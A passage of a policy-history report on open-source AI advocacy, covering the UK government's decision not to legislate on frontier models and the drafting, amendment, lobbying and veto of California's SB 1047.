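- existing legal powers would not be enough
- new duties would reduce the risks significantly without unduly harming innovation or competition

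The third condition is probably the easiest to meet, since one uncooperative developer might be enough. The others require evidence that nobody had in early 2024, and the last also requires predicting how an industry will respond to a law. Ministers left open the possibility of later restrictions but put the burden of proof on whoever wanted them, as NTIA did in its report that July.

### OpenUK, the Lords and the competition authority

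Open-source advocates had several ways of reaching ministers in 2023. OpenUK, which represents people and companies working with open technology in Britain, brought engineers, lawyers and other specialists to a round table in July as part of the white paper consultation. Its *written evidence (LLM0115)* to the Lords committee in November recommended "light touch" regulation based on principles. OpenUK argued that existing law already covered most uses of AI, and thought a code of conduct could deal with much of the rest. It warned that only a few companies would be able to comply with complex legislation like the EU's.

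OpenUK had a stake in the matter as Meta's partner in the release of Llama 2 that July. Yet it departed from Meta's language, telling the committee that Llama 2 was not open source because its licence included commercial restrictions. It said lawmakers should distinguish between "shades of open", and compared treating them all alike to writing one law for lorries, cars and bicycles.

OpenUK complained that the government's discussions had included a few companies with open-source products but no representatives of the open-source community. It said British regulators had not taken enough account of that community's views. OpenUK may have exaggerated its exclusion to get a better hearing, but its complaint is still some evidence against the view that open-source groups were steering British policy in 2023.

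The Lords inquiry gave the campaigners their best platform. The committee heard 41 expert witnesses and received more than 900 pages of written evidence. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face told members that openness brought transparency and let a wider community improve the technology. Andreessen Horowitz warned against letting large AI companies form a "government-protected cartel" on the basis of speculative claims about risk. In the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), Rob Sherman of Meta praised the British government's approach and made the familiar argument that open software is more secure. But he added that his company was "not dogmatic" about open source and had kept some models closed.

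Members also heard concerns about open models. Microsoft and Google said they supported open technology in general but wanted more safeguards for powerful models. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, opposed gaps in regulation that might exempt open models. Hogarth told the committee that closed systems gave governments something closer to an "off switch".

The committee published its report on 2 February 2024. Members declined to favour either side, and recommended that the government make market competition an explicit policy objective and avoid rules that "stifle low-risk open access model providers". The first recommendation probably came from Ben Brooks of Stability AI, who had asked the committee in September to make "open innovation and competition in AI an explicit policy objective". Members quoted him in their report and adopted his request without the words "open innovation".

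They also took up the campaigners' warnings about regulatory capture, citing Andreessen Horowitz and OpenUK among others, but observed that open developers, like their opponents, wanted rules that would benefit them. They recommended that officials test their own policies against outside criticism, publish proposed technical standards for consultation, and disclose more about how senior advisers dealt with financial conflicts of interest. Camrose had promised only to remove barriers to smaller companies.

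The committee went further on safety tests than ministers or most campaigners wanted. It called for mandatory tests of high-risk, high-impact models and thought it "naïve" to rely on voluntary commitments from a few firms. Members thought it unlikely that a catastrophe would kill more than 1,000 people in Britain within three years, but did not rule it out. Their report included both the campaigners' arguments on competition and a demand for binding law.

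The Competition and Markets Authority had meanwhile reviewed the market for foundation models, and concluded in September 2023 that good outcomes would require "a range of models pushing at the frontier", including both open-source and closed ones. This was probably the most favourable statement about open models from any British public body that year. The authority's job is to prevent a few companies from dominating a market, so it had reason to want open competitors regardless of the campaign. It did not decide in its review whether open models were safe.

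### Whether the campaign kept ministers from legislating

The campaigners were too late to shape the white paper, but they may have helped to preserve its approach once Sunak began to focus on frontier risk. OpenUK held its round table seven months before the government's response, and most of the Lords hearings took place between the two, in the autumn.

The wording of the response is modest evidence that the campaigners had influence. It mentions "innovation, transparency, and accountability", benefits that Sherman and Solaiman had claimed for open models, but so had almost everyone else who wrote about them. It contains no distinctive phrase comparable to "marginal risk" in the American report. Ministers said they were "working closely with the open source community" to understand its needs, three months after OpenUK had complained of being ignored, which suggests that they had begun listening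 to the campaigners. The committee deserves little credit for the response because its report appeared only days earlier, though ministers had known since the autumn that its members were interested in open models.

Ministers explained the decision to wait by arguing that early rules might miss the real risks, go out of date quickly or stifle innovation. They did not attribute the decision to open-source advocates. In her foreword, Donelan listed Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic as supporters of the government's approach, along with unnamed start-ups, academics and civil society groups. All four companies keep their leading models closed, and OpenAI and Microsoft had backed licensing in the United States that year. Their support did more than anything the campaigners said to make it easier for ministers to do without a law, because a law would mainly have covered these four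 companies.

Sunak spoke in support of open source in May 2024. His remarks are better evidence of his views at that time than of his reasons for not legislating in 2023. He had little time to act on those views, since he called a general election the same month.

Several other causes would probably have been enough to keep the UK from legislating. The government already had a policy of relying on existing regulators, so it was easier to persuade it to wait than to pass a law on frontier AI. It had just created an institute to gather the evidence it said it lacked. It also hoped that a reputation for safe AI would attract jobs and investment, and most of the roughly 3,170 AI companies in Britain were very small. Even the Lords committee, which praised the government's overall approach, could not persuade ministers to make safety tests compulsory.

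The campaign's most likely effect in Britain was to persuade ministers that open release was worth protecting in any future law. There is little evidence that ministers were ever about to legislate and that open-source advocates stopped them.

### Labour's promise of a bill

In its manifesto for the July 2024 election, Labour promised binding regulation for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. After it won, it committed in the King's Speech, which sets out a government's plans for legislation, to seek appropriate rules for these developers, but it did not name a bill. In November, Peter Kyle, the new technology secretary, said he would legislate within the next year to make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding.

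Such a law could have required developers of the largest open models to submit them for testing before publication, though it would not have banned open weights. Stowell, a senior Conservative whose committee had recommended mandatory tests, agreed with the campaigners that any bill should leave room for open developers. In a Lords debate that month she urged the government to avoid policies that would "limit open source AI development" or exclude smaller companies, according to Computer Weekly's *Conservative peer urges government not to limit open source AI*. She had told OpenUK's conference in February that the government must not take sides between open and closed technology, as Computing's *'Open source must be part of AI future', Lords committee* reported.

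The bill did not appear. In February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed it to stay in line with the Trump administration and feared regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. The same month, the AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, with more emphasis on crime and national security. In June the Guardian reported a further delay because Kyle now wanted a broader bill that also covered copyright.

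Copyright had become the most bitter AI dispute in Parliament. Publishers and artists objected to companies training models on their work without permission, and Stowell's committee had made the same complaint in 2024. By combining copyright with frontier safety, Kyle tied a measure that would have affected a handful of companies to a dispute between two large industries.

The reported reasons for the delay concerned American policy, investment and copyright rather than open weights. Open-source advocates may have lobbied Labour in private, but the government had enough reasons to hold back without any lobbying. The change of American president probably mattered most. In 2023, Britain was waiting for evidence while President Biden required reports from large developers. By 2025, it would have been regulating mainly American companies against the new president's wishes.

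On 7 September 2026 the government published an AI policy update that listed no frontier bill. A week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. Its proposal would depart from the white paper, which divided regulation among existing bodies, and would be a larger undertaking than the measure Labour had promised in 2024.

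## SB 1047's text and the open-source objections to it

Legislators in California, unlike those in Washington and London, voted on a bill on frontier models. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists eleven later versions, and the governor vetoed the last one that September. Open-source advocates objected to particular clauses, and Wiener and his colleagues rewrote several of them, so an objection that was accurate in April could be out of date by August.

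### What developers would have had to do

The final version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model only if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations, the figure in Biden's executive order, and the computation cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Even the largest Llama 3.1 model would have fallen below the compute threshold.

The cost test would have mattered more as computing became cheaper. If the price halved, a developer could use 2 × 10²⁶ operations before spending $100 million. Starting in 2027, a state agency could have changed the compute threshold, but only the legislature could have changed the dollar figure, apart from inflation adjustments. These provisions largely answered the campaigners' 2023 complaint that a fixed compute threshold would eventually catch ordinary models.

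The bill was meant to prevent "critical harms", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Harm on that scale also counted if a model caused it while acting with little human oversight and its conduct would be a serious crime if a person did it. The term also covered other harms of similar gravity.

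Before training a covered model, the developer would have had to protect it against theft and unsafe modification, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol would have had to explain how the developer would test for dangers, including those that might appear after someone modified the model. The developer would also have had to publish the protocol, but could have removed trade secrets and details that might endanger the public.

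Before releasing a model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or "materially enable" a critical harm, and keep records that would let others repeat the tests. The bill would also have required the developer to take reasonable care to install safeguards and make the model's actions traceable. From 2026, the developer would have needed an independent audit every year. A senior officer would have had to sign an annual statement of compliance, and the company would have had to report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours.

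The attorney general could have sued a developer that broke these rules. If the violation harmed people or property, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for a later violation. For a model that barely met the cost test, the maximum fines would have been $10 million and $30 million. The attorney general could also have sought damages or asked a court to stop a dangerous release before it caused any harm.

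### Whether it was a licence

SB 1047 would not have required developers to get a licence or any other approval before training or releasing a model. *SB 1047* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 18 June, made the same point. But the bill would have forbidden developers to release a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. The developer would have judged that risk first, and the attorney general could have challenged the judgement in court.

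Opponents argued that the bill would still keep developers from building models. The California Chamber of Commerce, which the committee quoted at length, criticized the limited duty exemption. This excused a developer from most of the bill if its model would have no hazardous capability. The Chamber complained of a "perpetual catch-22" in which a developer had to train a model to test it but could not train it before qualifying for the exemption.

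The 5 June text, which was then before the Assembly, instead provided that a developer "may determine" that a model qualified for the exemption. A developer that did not claim the exemption could still train its model if it took the required precautions and no unreasonable risk remained, and it could claim the exemption later based on its tests. The committee agreed with the Chamber that this arrangement was confusing and abolished the exemption.

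The committee's amendments brought the bill closer to a licensing scheme. From 2028, a developer would have needed a certificate from a private, state-accredited auditor before releasing a covered model. The final text required only annual audits, which a developer did not have to pass before release.

### The main versions

Wiener narrowed the bill in early June, the Assembly committee rewrote much of it later that month, and Wiener announced further amendments on 15 August.

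| | 16 April | 5 June | 20 June (committee amendments) | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered model | More than 10²⁶ operations, or expected to perform as well as a 2024 model of that size | More than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million | The same | The same |
| When further training creates a new model | Never | Above 25% of the original's computation | From 3 × 10²⁵ operations | From 3 × 10²⁵ operations, if the cost exceeds $10 million |
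| What the developer must be able to shut down | Copies and derivatives held by "a person" | Those held by the developer or a computing cluster's operator, except under standard licences | Training, the covered model, and derivatives the developer controls | Training, and models and derivatives the developer controls |
| Standard for judging safety | "Reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" |
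| State body | Frontier Model Division | Frontier Model Division | The Division, under a board of five | A board of nine and an existing agency |

The April version of SB 1047 would have created the Frontier Model Division, a new regulator inside California's technology department. The Division would have reviewed developers' certifications, which company officers had to sign under penalty of perjury. It would also have issued safety guidance, charged fees and advised the attorney general on violations. It had to consult a committee on open-source AI, which could suggest tax credits for open developers whose models fell outside the bill. So Wiener and his colleagues were already trying to accommodate open developers in April, before most of the amendments.

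In August Wiener removed the Division, the open-source advisory committee and the threat of perjury. The Government Operations Agency, an existing department, took over updating the compute threshold, writing guidance and regulating auditors. It needed the approval of a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, with one seat reserved for the open-source community.

### Liability for other people's changes

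Open developers feared being held responsible for what strangers did with their models, and the April text of SB 1047 gave them good reason. Before releasing a model that did not qualify for the exemption, a developer had to put in place reasonable safeguards to prevent anyone from using it to create a derivative model that caused a critical harm. The bill counted any copy of a model, modified or not, as a derivative, and excluded only an "entirely independently trained" model. If another company had doubled the original model's training, the result would still have been a derivative, and the main duties would have stayed with the original developer.

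Under the 5 June version, a fine-tuned model no longer counted as a derivative if the fine-tuning used more than 25% of the computation used to train the original. The committee replaced this with a fixed threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at which the company doing the fine-tuning became the developer of a new covered model. For an original trained with 10²⁶ operations, the two rules are similar. For one trained with 10²⁷, the fixed threshold is only 3% of the original computation, so responsibility would have passed to the company doing the fine-tuning much sooner.

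The threshold still depended on computation alone in July, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024). Wiener added the $10 million test in August. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that agencies could not alter the new dollar threshold and that only a company's own fine-tuning counted toward the compute threshold.

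To see how the final rule would have operated, suppose a developer publishes the weights of a model that it trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations for $200 million, or $1 per 10¹⁸ operations. A medical software company downloads the model and fine-tunes it on clinical records.

If the company spends $2 million, it uses

$2 million × 10¹⁸ operations per dollar = 2 × 10²⁴ operations

This is below both thresholds, so the company is not a developer under the bill and does not need a protocol, an audit or a way to shut the model down.

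If it spends $40 million, it uses 4 × 10²⁵ operations and passes both thresholds. It has then created a new covered model and takes on all of a developer's duties. Under the 5 June rule, the threshold for this model would have been 25% of 2 × 10²⁶ operations, or 5 × 10²⁵, so the $40 million version would have remained a derivative.

At these prices, 3 × 10²⁵ operations cost $30 million, so the $10 million threshold makes no difference. It would matter only if the price of computing fell by more than two-thirds. The company would then have to spend more than $10 million to meet the threshold, even though 3 × 10²⁵ operations would cost less.

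The $10 million rule protected people who adapted open models more than those who published them. If a modifier stayed below the thresholds, the original developer could still be the only one with duties. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024), a fine-tuned copy counted as a "covered model derivative" only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this definition left a gap, because the $2 million medical model was neither a covered model nor a derivative.

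An open developer would have been unwise to rely on this gap. It would still have had to test for the risks of "post-training modifications", which included removing safeguards and fine-tuning at any cost. A court could also have found that the original model materially enabled the harm, whatever the legal status of the altered copy. Many open-source licences disclaim liability, but the bill would have voided any contract term that waived liability for violating it or shifted that liability to users.

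A developer could therefore have been liable for a stranger's derivative of its model, but only if the developer had broken one of its own duties. The bill excluded harm if an ordinary person could reasonably have found the dangerous information elsewhere. It also excluded harm that the developer's creation or release of the model had not caused or materially enabled. Calvin explained that, under this second exclusion, a developer would not be responsible if the attacker could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch.

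These exclusions resemble the idea of marginal risk, which NTIA adopted in its report that July. Earlier versions of the bill applied the idea more broadly, counting only harms that would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without a covered model. The committee thought this excused too much. For example, if a robot went on a stabbing spree, the bill might not cover its maker, because he could have used a knife himself. SB 1047 put the burden of producing evidence on the developer, whereas NTIA had put it on those who wanted restrictions.

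### Shutting down copies

The objection about shutdown was also strongest in April, when the bill required a developer to be able to stop its model, including "all copies and derivative models", on every computer in the custody, control or possession of "a person". "A person" may have been meant to refer to the developer, but it could cover anyone who had downloaded the weights, and an open developer could not have switched off their copies.

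The 5 June version limited the duty to copies held by the original developer or the operator of a computing cluster. It also excluded models obtained under a licence offered to everyone without negotiation, which describes most open releases. The Chamber of Commerce found the exclusion difficult to interpret and "altogether insufficient".

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection then replaced it with a simpler rule that limited the duty to derivatives the developer controlled. Unmodified copies also counted as derivatives, so downloaded models fell outside the duty. The committee wrote that open-source users could "rest easy" because their models would contain no permanent kill switch. One item on the committee's list, "a covered model", lacked this limit until the final text added the words "controlled by a developer".

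That settled the objection but made the duty much less useful for open models. A developer could have stopped its own training run or servers, but not downloaded copies that someone might be misusing. The bill separately required operators of large computing clusters to be able to cut off customers who rented enough computing power to train a covered model, whether those customers were training models or running them. The state could therefore have acted against some downloaded models through the company that supplied the computing power.

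### Promises about later misuse

Under the April version of SB 1047, a developer seeking the limited duty exemption would have had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. The developer also had to account for modifications after training, including those by experts trying to bring out such capabilities. Few developers could have made that claim about a powerful open model, because anyone could retrain its weights and the developer could not know everything people would do with it.

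The 5 June wording asked for "reasonable assurance" and explained that this did not mean full or practical certainty. Even so, the committee doubted that developers could give it. It compared leaked figures for GPT-4, which suggested that OpenAI had trained the model on 13 trillion tokens, with OpenAI's statement that fine-tuning begins to change a model's behaviour after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens:

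13 trillion ÷ 200,000 = 65 million

A model's behaviour can therefore start to change after fine-tuning on one 65-millionth as much text as it was originally trained on. Yet the original developer would have had to vouch for the model's safety under any amount of fine-tuning up to nearly a third of the original training computation. The committee, which supported the bill, wrote that "it is not clear that this is possible". It did not change the standard, but it let the Frontier Model Division revise the fine-tuning threshold starting in 2027.

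In August, Wiener changed the standard to "reasonable care", a familiar test in American negligence law. A developer would have had to act as a reasonable person would in its position, and would not have been at fault merely because its model turned out to be dangerous. A court could have considered how good the developer's safety protocol was, whether the developer had followed it, and how thoroughly it had investigated the risks.

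Courts could also compare the protocol with those of companies that had "comparably powerful models". This might have counted against open developers, because most companies near the threshold kept their weights private and could monitor their users. A judge might have accepted that a developer cannot monitor users after an open release, or decided that a careful company would not have published the weights.

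The ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk raised the same difficulty. Suppose a model can give useful help with a biological weapon but refuses. A closed developer might be able to release it lawfully by keeping that refusal in place and blocking suspicious users. An open developer would have to assume that someone would remove the refusal, as researchers had done with Llama 2, so it could lawfully publish the weights only if the model was acceptably safe without its safeguards.

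The bill would have effectively banned publishing the weights of a sufficiently dangerous model. None of the amendments removed this effect, and it was the strongest open-source objection to the final text. Supporters could reply that treating open-weight models more strictly was justified because publication is irreversible.

### Who got credit for the changes

Accounts of the June amendments mostly credit industry in general. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* treats the 5 June changes as a response to industry groups' concerns. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, the blogger Zvi, who supported the bill and had no reason to flatter its opponents, blamed industry lobbying for the same changes. He thought the new definition of a covered model severely weakened the bill. Neither he nor MultiState singled out open-source groups.

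The committee did single out the open-source community when it introduced its amendment to the shutdown requirement, writing that the requirement had been a source of "constant consternation for the open-source community". This is good evidence that the open-source objection influenced the clause, because legislative staff wrote it at the time to explain a specific change. But the letter the committee quoted came from the Chamber of Commerce, which spoke for many kinds of businesses.

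Calvin credited "industry, academic, and open-source stakeholders" together for the August amendments. He presented the $10 million threshold as a way to "further protect the open-source ecosystem", but did not link the other main changes to open source. He attributed the removal of the Frontier Model Division to people worried about bureaucracy, and the new standard of care to the difficulty of foreseeing how models will behave. His organisation sponsored the bill and gained from presenting it as a compromise, so his list of those consulted is weaker evidence than the committee's explanation.

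Anthropic's influence is a competing explanation for the August changes. TechRepublic's headline, *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*, attributed the amendments to the company. As a closed developer, Anthropic would have had reason to want a more forgiving standard of care and a smaller regulator regardless of what open developers thought. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that some people thought the changes weakened the bill but made it more likely to pass the Assembly, which gave Wiener another reason to accept them.

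### The objections of 2023 and 2024 compared

Several arguments over SB 1047 continued the 2023 campaign. The Chamber of Commerce wrote that liability should rest with the user who intended the harm, which is close to the earlier demand for rules on uses rather than models. The complaints about the shutdown and assurance clauses were new because the 2023 federal proposals had contained no such clauses.

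| Issue | Same as in 2023? | Did the final text meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| No licence to build or release models | Same demand | Mostly; no prior approval, but a court could block a release |
| No ban on publishing weights | Same demand | Partly; publication was lawful unless the risk was unreasonable |
| Lighter duties for open developers | Same demand | No for those who publish covered models; yes for most people who fine-tune them |
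| Rules on uses rather than models | Same demand | No |
| Compute thresholds will catch ordinary models | Same complaint | Largely, through the $100 million test |
| Public computing power for researchers | Same as LAION's request to the EU | Partly; a plan for a public cluster, CalCompute, if legislators funded it |
| Liability for derivative models | An old worry, now about a specific legal duty | Partly, through the fine-tuning thresholds and the "materially enabled" test |
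| Shutdown of downloaded copies | New | Yes |
| Assurance about later misuse | New | Partly, through the "reasonable care" standard |

The newer objections did better because they concerned wording that legislators could change without abandoning the bill. Limiting the shutdown requirement to models under the developer's control took a few words, and the sponsors gave up little because no developer could have complied with the broader duty. But Wiener would have had to write a different bill to regulate uses instead of models.

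## Who opposed SB 1047, why it was vetoed and what followed

SB 1047 passed the California Senate by 32 votes to 1 in May 2024 and the Assembly by 49 to 15 in late August, according to JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024). The bill's opponents had won amendments but lost every vote. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. An override would have required two-thirds of each house, which in the 80-seat Assembly is 54 votes, five more than the bill had received.

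### Opponents from the 2023 campaign

Several of the 2023 campaigners also opposed SB 1047. *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024) lists Andreessen Horowitz, Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng among the bill's critics. Ng said he had spoken to the bill's author, Scott Wiener, and did not think the amendments addressed the industry's concerns. He wanted laws against particular harms, such as nonconsensual deepfake pornography, which fits the campaign's earlier demand to regulate uses rather than models.

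The campaigners now also had a permanent organisation. IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance in December 2023 with more than 50 founding members and collaborators, including Hugging Face, Stability AI, the Linux Foundation, NASA and several universities, according to the AI Alliance. In May 2024 it published *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*, which cited Mozilla's 2023 joint statement to support its claim that openness makes AI safer.

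The AI Alliance preferred that California regulate high-risk applications instead of the development of models. If legislators kept the bill's structure, the Alliance wanted three changes. Legislators made one of them, limiting the shutdown duty to models under the developer's control. They did not add exceptions for open-source developers throughout the bill, and they abolished the limited duty exemption, which the Alliance had wanted them to make easier to use. In a second statement, published before Newsom decided, the Alliance supported a veto. It said its concerns from May "remain" and did not mention the amendments.

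Hugging Face's position was more mixed. Yacine Jernite, a researcher there, told Goldman that the aim of making developers more accountable was "definitely in line" with what the company had said about earlier proposals. But he objected that the bill's drafters misunderstood who trains models. Public bodies, charities and coalitions of researchers also train them, not just large companies, and scientists rely on the results. In August Hugging Face joined Mozilla and EleutherAI, two other leading participants in the 2023 campaign, in sending Wiener comments on how the bill might affect open-source developers.

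### New opponents

About 140 AI start-ups signed Y Combinator's letter against the bill, according to Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill*. Y Combinator, which funds and trains start-ups, was new to the dispute as an organisation, but its chief executive, Garry Tan, had signed Meta's 2023 statement on openness.

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, wrote in an opinion article that the bill would harm American innovation. Fortune (2024) reported that her start-up, World Labs, had raised $230 million. Andreessen Horowitz was one of its investors.

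Opposition from members of Congress was more unusual, because they have no vote on state laws. Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat from Silicon Valley and the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote to Wiener on 7 August that she rarely commented on state bills and had not expected this one to move so quickly (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). In a later letter to the Assembly's speaker, also published by House Science Committee Democrats, members of Congress called AI safety "fundamentally an unsolved technical challenge". They considered the tests and standards that developers would need "significantly underdeveloped", an objection that applies to closed models as much as to open ones. Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the House, who represents San Francisco, also opposed the bill.

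OpenAI joined the opponents in August, although Sam Altman had asked Congress for a stricter scheme fifteen months earlier. OpenAI kept its leading models closed, so it had little reason to worry about liability for downloaded copies. It argued instead that the federal government should make the rules. Google thanked Newsom after the veto, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024).

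Other large companies had opposed the bill through their trade associations since February, while many start-up founders and investors became vocal only in late spring, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*. Venture capitalists had financial reasons to object that went beyond open source. The National Venture Capital Association pointed out in its *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024) that more than 4,200 Californian AI start-ups had raised $159 billion since 2020.

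The large developers were divided. Elon Musk supported the bill even though his company xAI trains large models. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in June that it was too early for such a law, but after the August amendments his company told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

### More aggressive methods

In 2023 the open-source advocates had mostly written to officials, testified and signed general statements. In 2024 they also tried to mobilise the public. Andreessen Horowitz set up a website, stopsb1047.com, with a form letter for Californians to send to their representatives. The site claimed the bill would "let China take the lead on AI development", according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. The firm also used its podcast to tell founders what they could do about the bill, and its chief legal officer wrote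 to Wiener that the bill was unconstitutional. Pluribus News described a "lobbying blitz" by both sides before the veto.

The change probably came because SB 1047 was moving quickly through a legislature, whereas in Washington there had been no licensing bill to stop. Anjney Midha of Andreessen Horowitz, who had signed Mozilla's joint statement in 2023, said on the podcast that start-ups felt "blindsided", according to the firm. But Wiener had published an outline of the bill in September 2023, and he said Y Combinator was among the first organisations he had asked for comments that year.

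Opponents could also now cite Congress's inaction against the bill. In a coalition letter published by the R Street Institute, they warned that SB 1047 was inconsistent with the direction the US Senate's AI working group had suggested, and that California would be "an unfortunate outlier". They were claiming much more agreement than the senators had reached, since the senators' May 2024 roadmap had left nearly every question about frontier models open.

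### The dispute over jail

In its letter, Y Combinator made the most disputed claim of the campaign against SB 1047, that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". The claim referred to the annual compliance certificate, which the bill required a company officer to sign under penalty of perjury until Wiener removed that penalty in August. The certificate had to describe the critical harms the model might reasonably cause and the risk that the company's precautions would fail to prevent them.

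Wiener answered on 1 July in SafeSecureAI's *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), a letter on the supporters' website. He called the claim "categorically false" because perjury means knowingly making a false statement under oath. An officer who honestly failed to foresee a misuse would not have committed perjury.

In its reply of 2 August, a16z (2024) defended a weaker claim, that the bill created criminal liability in some cases. It argued that officers would have to swear to predictions and might be prosecuted for omitting a remote danger. Lawyers would therefore advise companies to list every conceivable risk, which would make the certificates less useful. The criticism was reasonable, but it does not support Y Combinator's claim, because a prosecutor would still have had to prove that the officer knew the statement was false. On its podcast page,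 a16z had been more careful, saying that "misrepresenting" a model's capabilities to the regulator could lead to jail.

The claim about jail was wrong, and by the time Newsom made his decision it was also out of date. The final bill, as reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), does not mention perjury.

### Other disputed claims

Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz also objected that the shutdown requirement could work as a ban on open-source AI. Wiener replied that the requirement applied only to models a developer controlled, and that in his view the bill had never required anyone to shut down derivatives outside their control. His first claim described the recent amendments fairly, but the second is hard to reconcile with the April text, which did not clearly limit the requirement to models under the developer's control.

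In its August reply, a16z claimed that the duty still applied to every covered model, "whether in the control of the developer or not". It had found a gap in the amended wording, which legislators later closed, but the duty already excluded downloaded copies.

Wiener made another mistake that mattered to open developers when he wrote that the attorney general could sue only if a developer neglected its safety duties "and if a catastrophe then occurs". According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an imminent threat to public safety was enough for a lawsuit, and a court could order the developer to delete the model and its weights.

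Some of the opponents' claims about start-ups were less accurate about what the bill said. a16z wrote that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. But a start-up that made small changes to a downloaded model would have stayed below the bill's fine-tuning threshold and had none of a developer's duties.

The fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ operations applied to further training of a model that already exceeded 10²⁶ operations. Andreessen Horowitz also warned that at least three existing models, including Llama 3.1, exceeded the threshold, but Meta had used that much computation to train Llama 3.1 from scratch. Wiener wrote that no publicly released model exceeded 10²⁶ operations. The firm complained with more justification that the threshold had no minimum cost, and Wiener added one of $10 million two weeks later.

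SB 1047 did not make clear whether companies could avoid it by leaving California, so a court would have had to decide. Y Combinator said that it would not apply to companies elsewhere, but the bill did not exempt them. Wiener replied that it would apply to anyone doing business in the state, but a16z correctly answered that the bill did not say so.

The bill's supporters said the members of Congress had made some of the same kinds of mistake. In his reply to Lofgren, SafeSecureAI's *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), Wiener called some of her claims "factually inaccurate". In SafeSecureAI's *Setting the Record Straight*, supporters disputed House Democrats' claim that developers would have to follow NIST testing guidance that did not yet exist, pointing out that NIST had published guidance in July. The bill's final text required developers only to "consider"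 such guidance.

These errors may have spread because prominent opponents relied on one another. Lovely gives an example in *Lies and deception*, a critical article about Andreessen Horowitz. Li and several House members made claims that Lovely considers false, Pelosi cited both when she came out against the bill, and OpenAI then cited Pelosi and the House members in its letter. Newsom was therefore hearing from many well-known people whose judgements were partly based on one another's.

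### What Newsom said

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to how the bill decided which models to cover. It applied only to the largest and most expensive models, but he argued that smaller, specialised ones might be equally or more dangerous. A law that left them out could give the public "a false sense of security".

He also objected that the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them, without considering whether the system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI capabilities were developing.

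Newsom rejected two arguments that many opponents had made. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he thought a California-only law might well be justified if Congress did nothing. He did not mention open source, model weights, derivative models or the shutdown requirement.

Newsom's second objection resembles the campaign's demand for rules on uses rather than models. His first, that the bill covered too few models, is almost the opposite of what open developers had argued. They had complained for over a year that compute thresholds would catch too many, and Wiener had added the $100 million test partly to protect start-ups.

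The difference would matter to a small company that adapts an open model with 7 billion weights to sort medical records. The company would have had no duties under SB 1047, but it might have had several under a law that followed Newsom's reasoning, because the model handles sensitive data. The original model's developer might have had some too, if legislators judged models by the danger they posed rather than their size.

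Newsom was willing to regulate AI in other ways. The Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024) lists 17 other AI bills he had signed in the previous 30 days. One of them, AB 2013, requires developers to publish information about their training data, much as the EU does, and has no compute threshold to exempt small open developers.

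### Whether open-source objections persuaded him

The opponents spoke out early enough that they could have influenced the veto. The AI Alliance published its first statement in May, four months before the veto, and Andreessen Horowitz's public campaign was under way by June.

The wording of the veto message is weak evidence of their influence. The Alliance had asked for a focus on applications that "pose high risks to public safety", and Newsom wrote about systems "deployed in high-risk environments". But the same idea underlies much of the EU's AI Act, and business groups had made similar arguments against SB 1047. The message also has no distinctive term like "marginal risk", which connected NTIA's report to the campaign's academic allies. Newsom cited the federal AI Safety Institute's work but not the NTIA report, published two months earlier.

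Newsom's remarks are better evidence. In mid-September, while he was still deciding, he told a technology conference in San Francisco that he was worried about the bill's "chilling effect", particularly on the open-source community. His audience would have liked to hear this, but he did name open source as a concern less than two weeks before the veto. No official did the same before Biden's executive order or the British decision to wait.

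The blogger Zvi, who supported the bill, did not believe the reasons in the veto message. He pointed out that Newsom had worried about the bill's effect on small developers and then rejected it for leaving them out. He doubted that Newsom would have signed a broader bill, which industry would have liked even less, and suggested that Newsom feared for innovation, gave in to lobbying or was thinking of running for president. Zvi had no inside knowledge, and a supporter of a defeated bill has reason to blame lobbyists. But if he was right that Newsom did not give his real reasons, the absence of open source from the message is weaker evidence that concerns about it played no part in the veto. The other explanations would remain just as possible.

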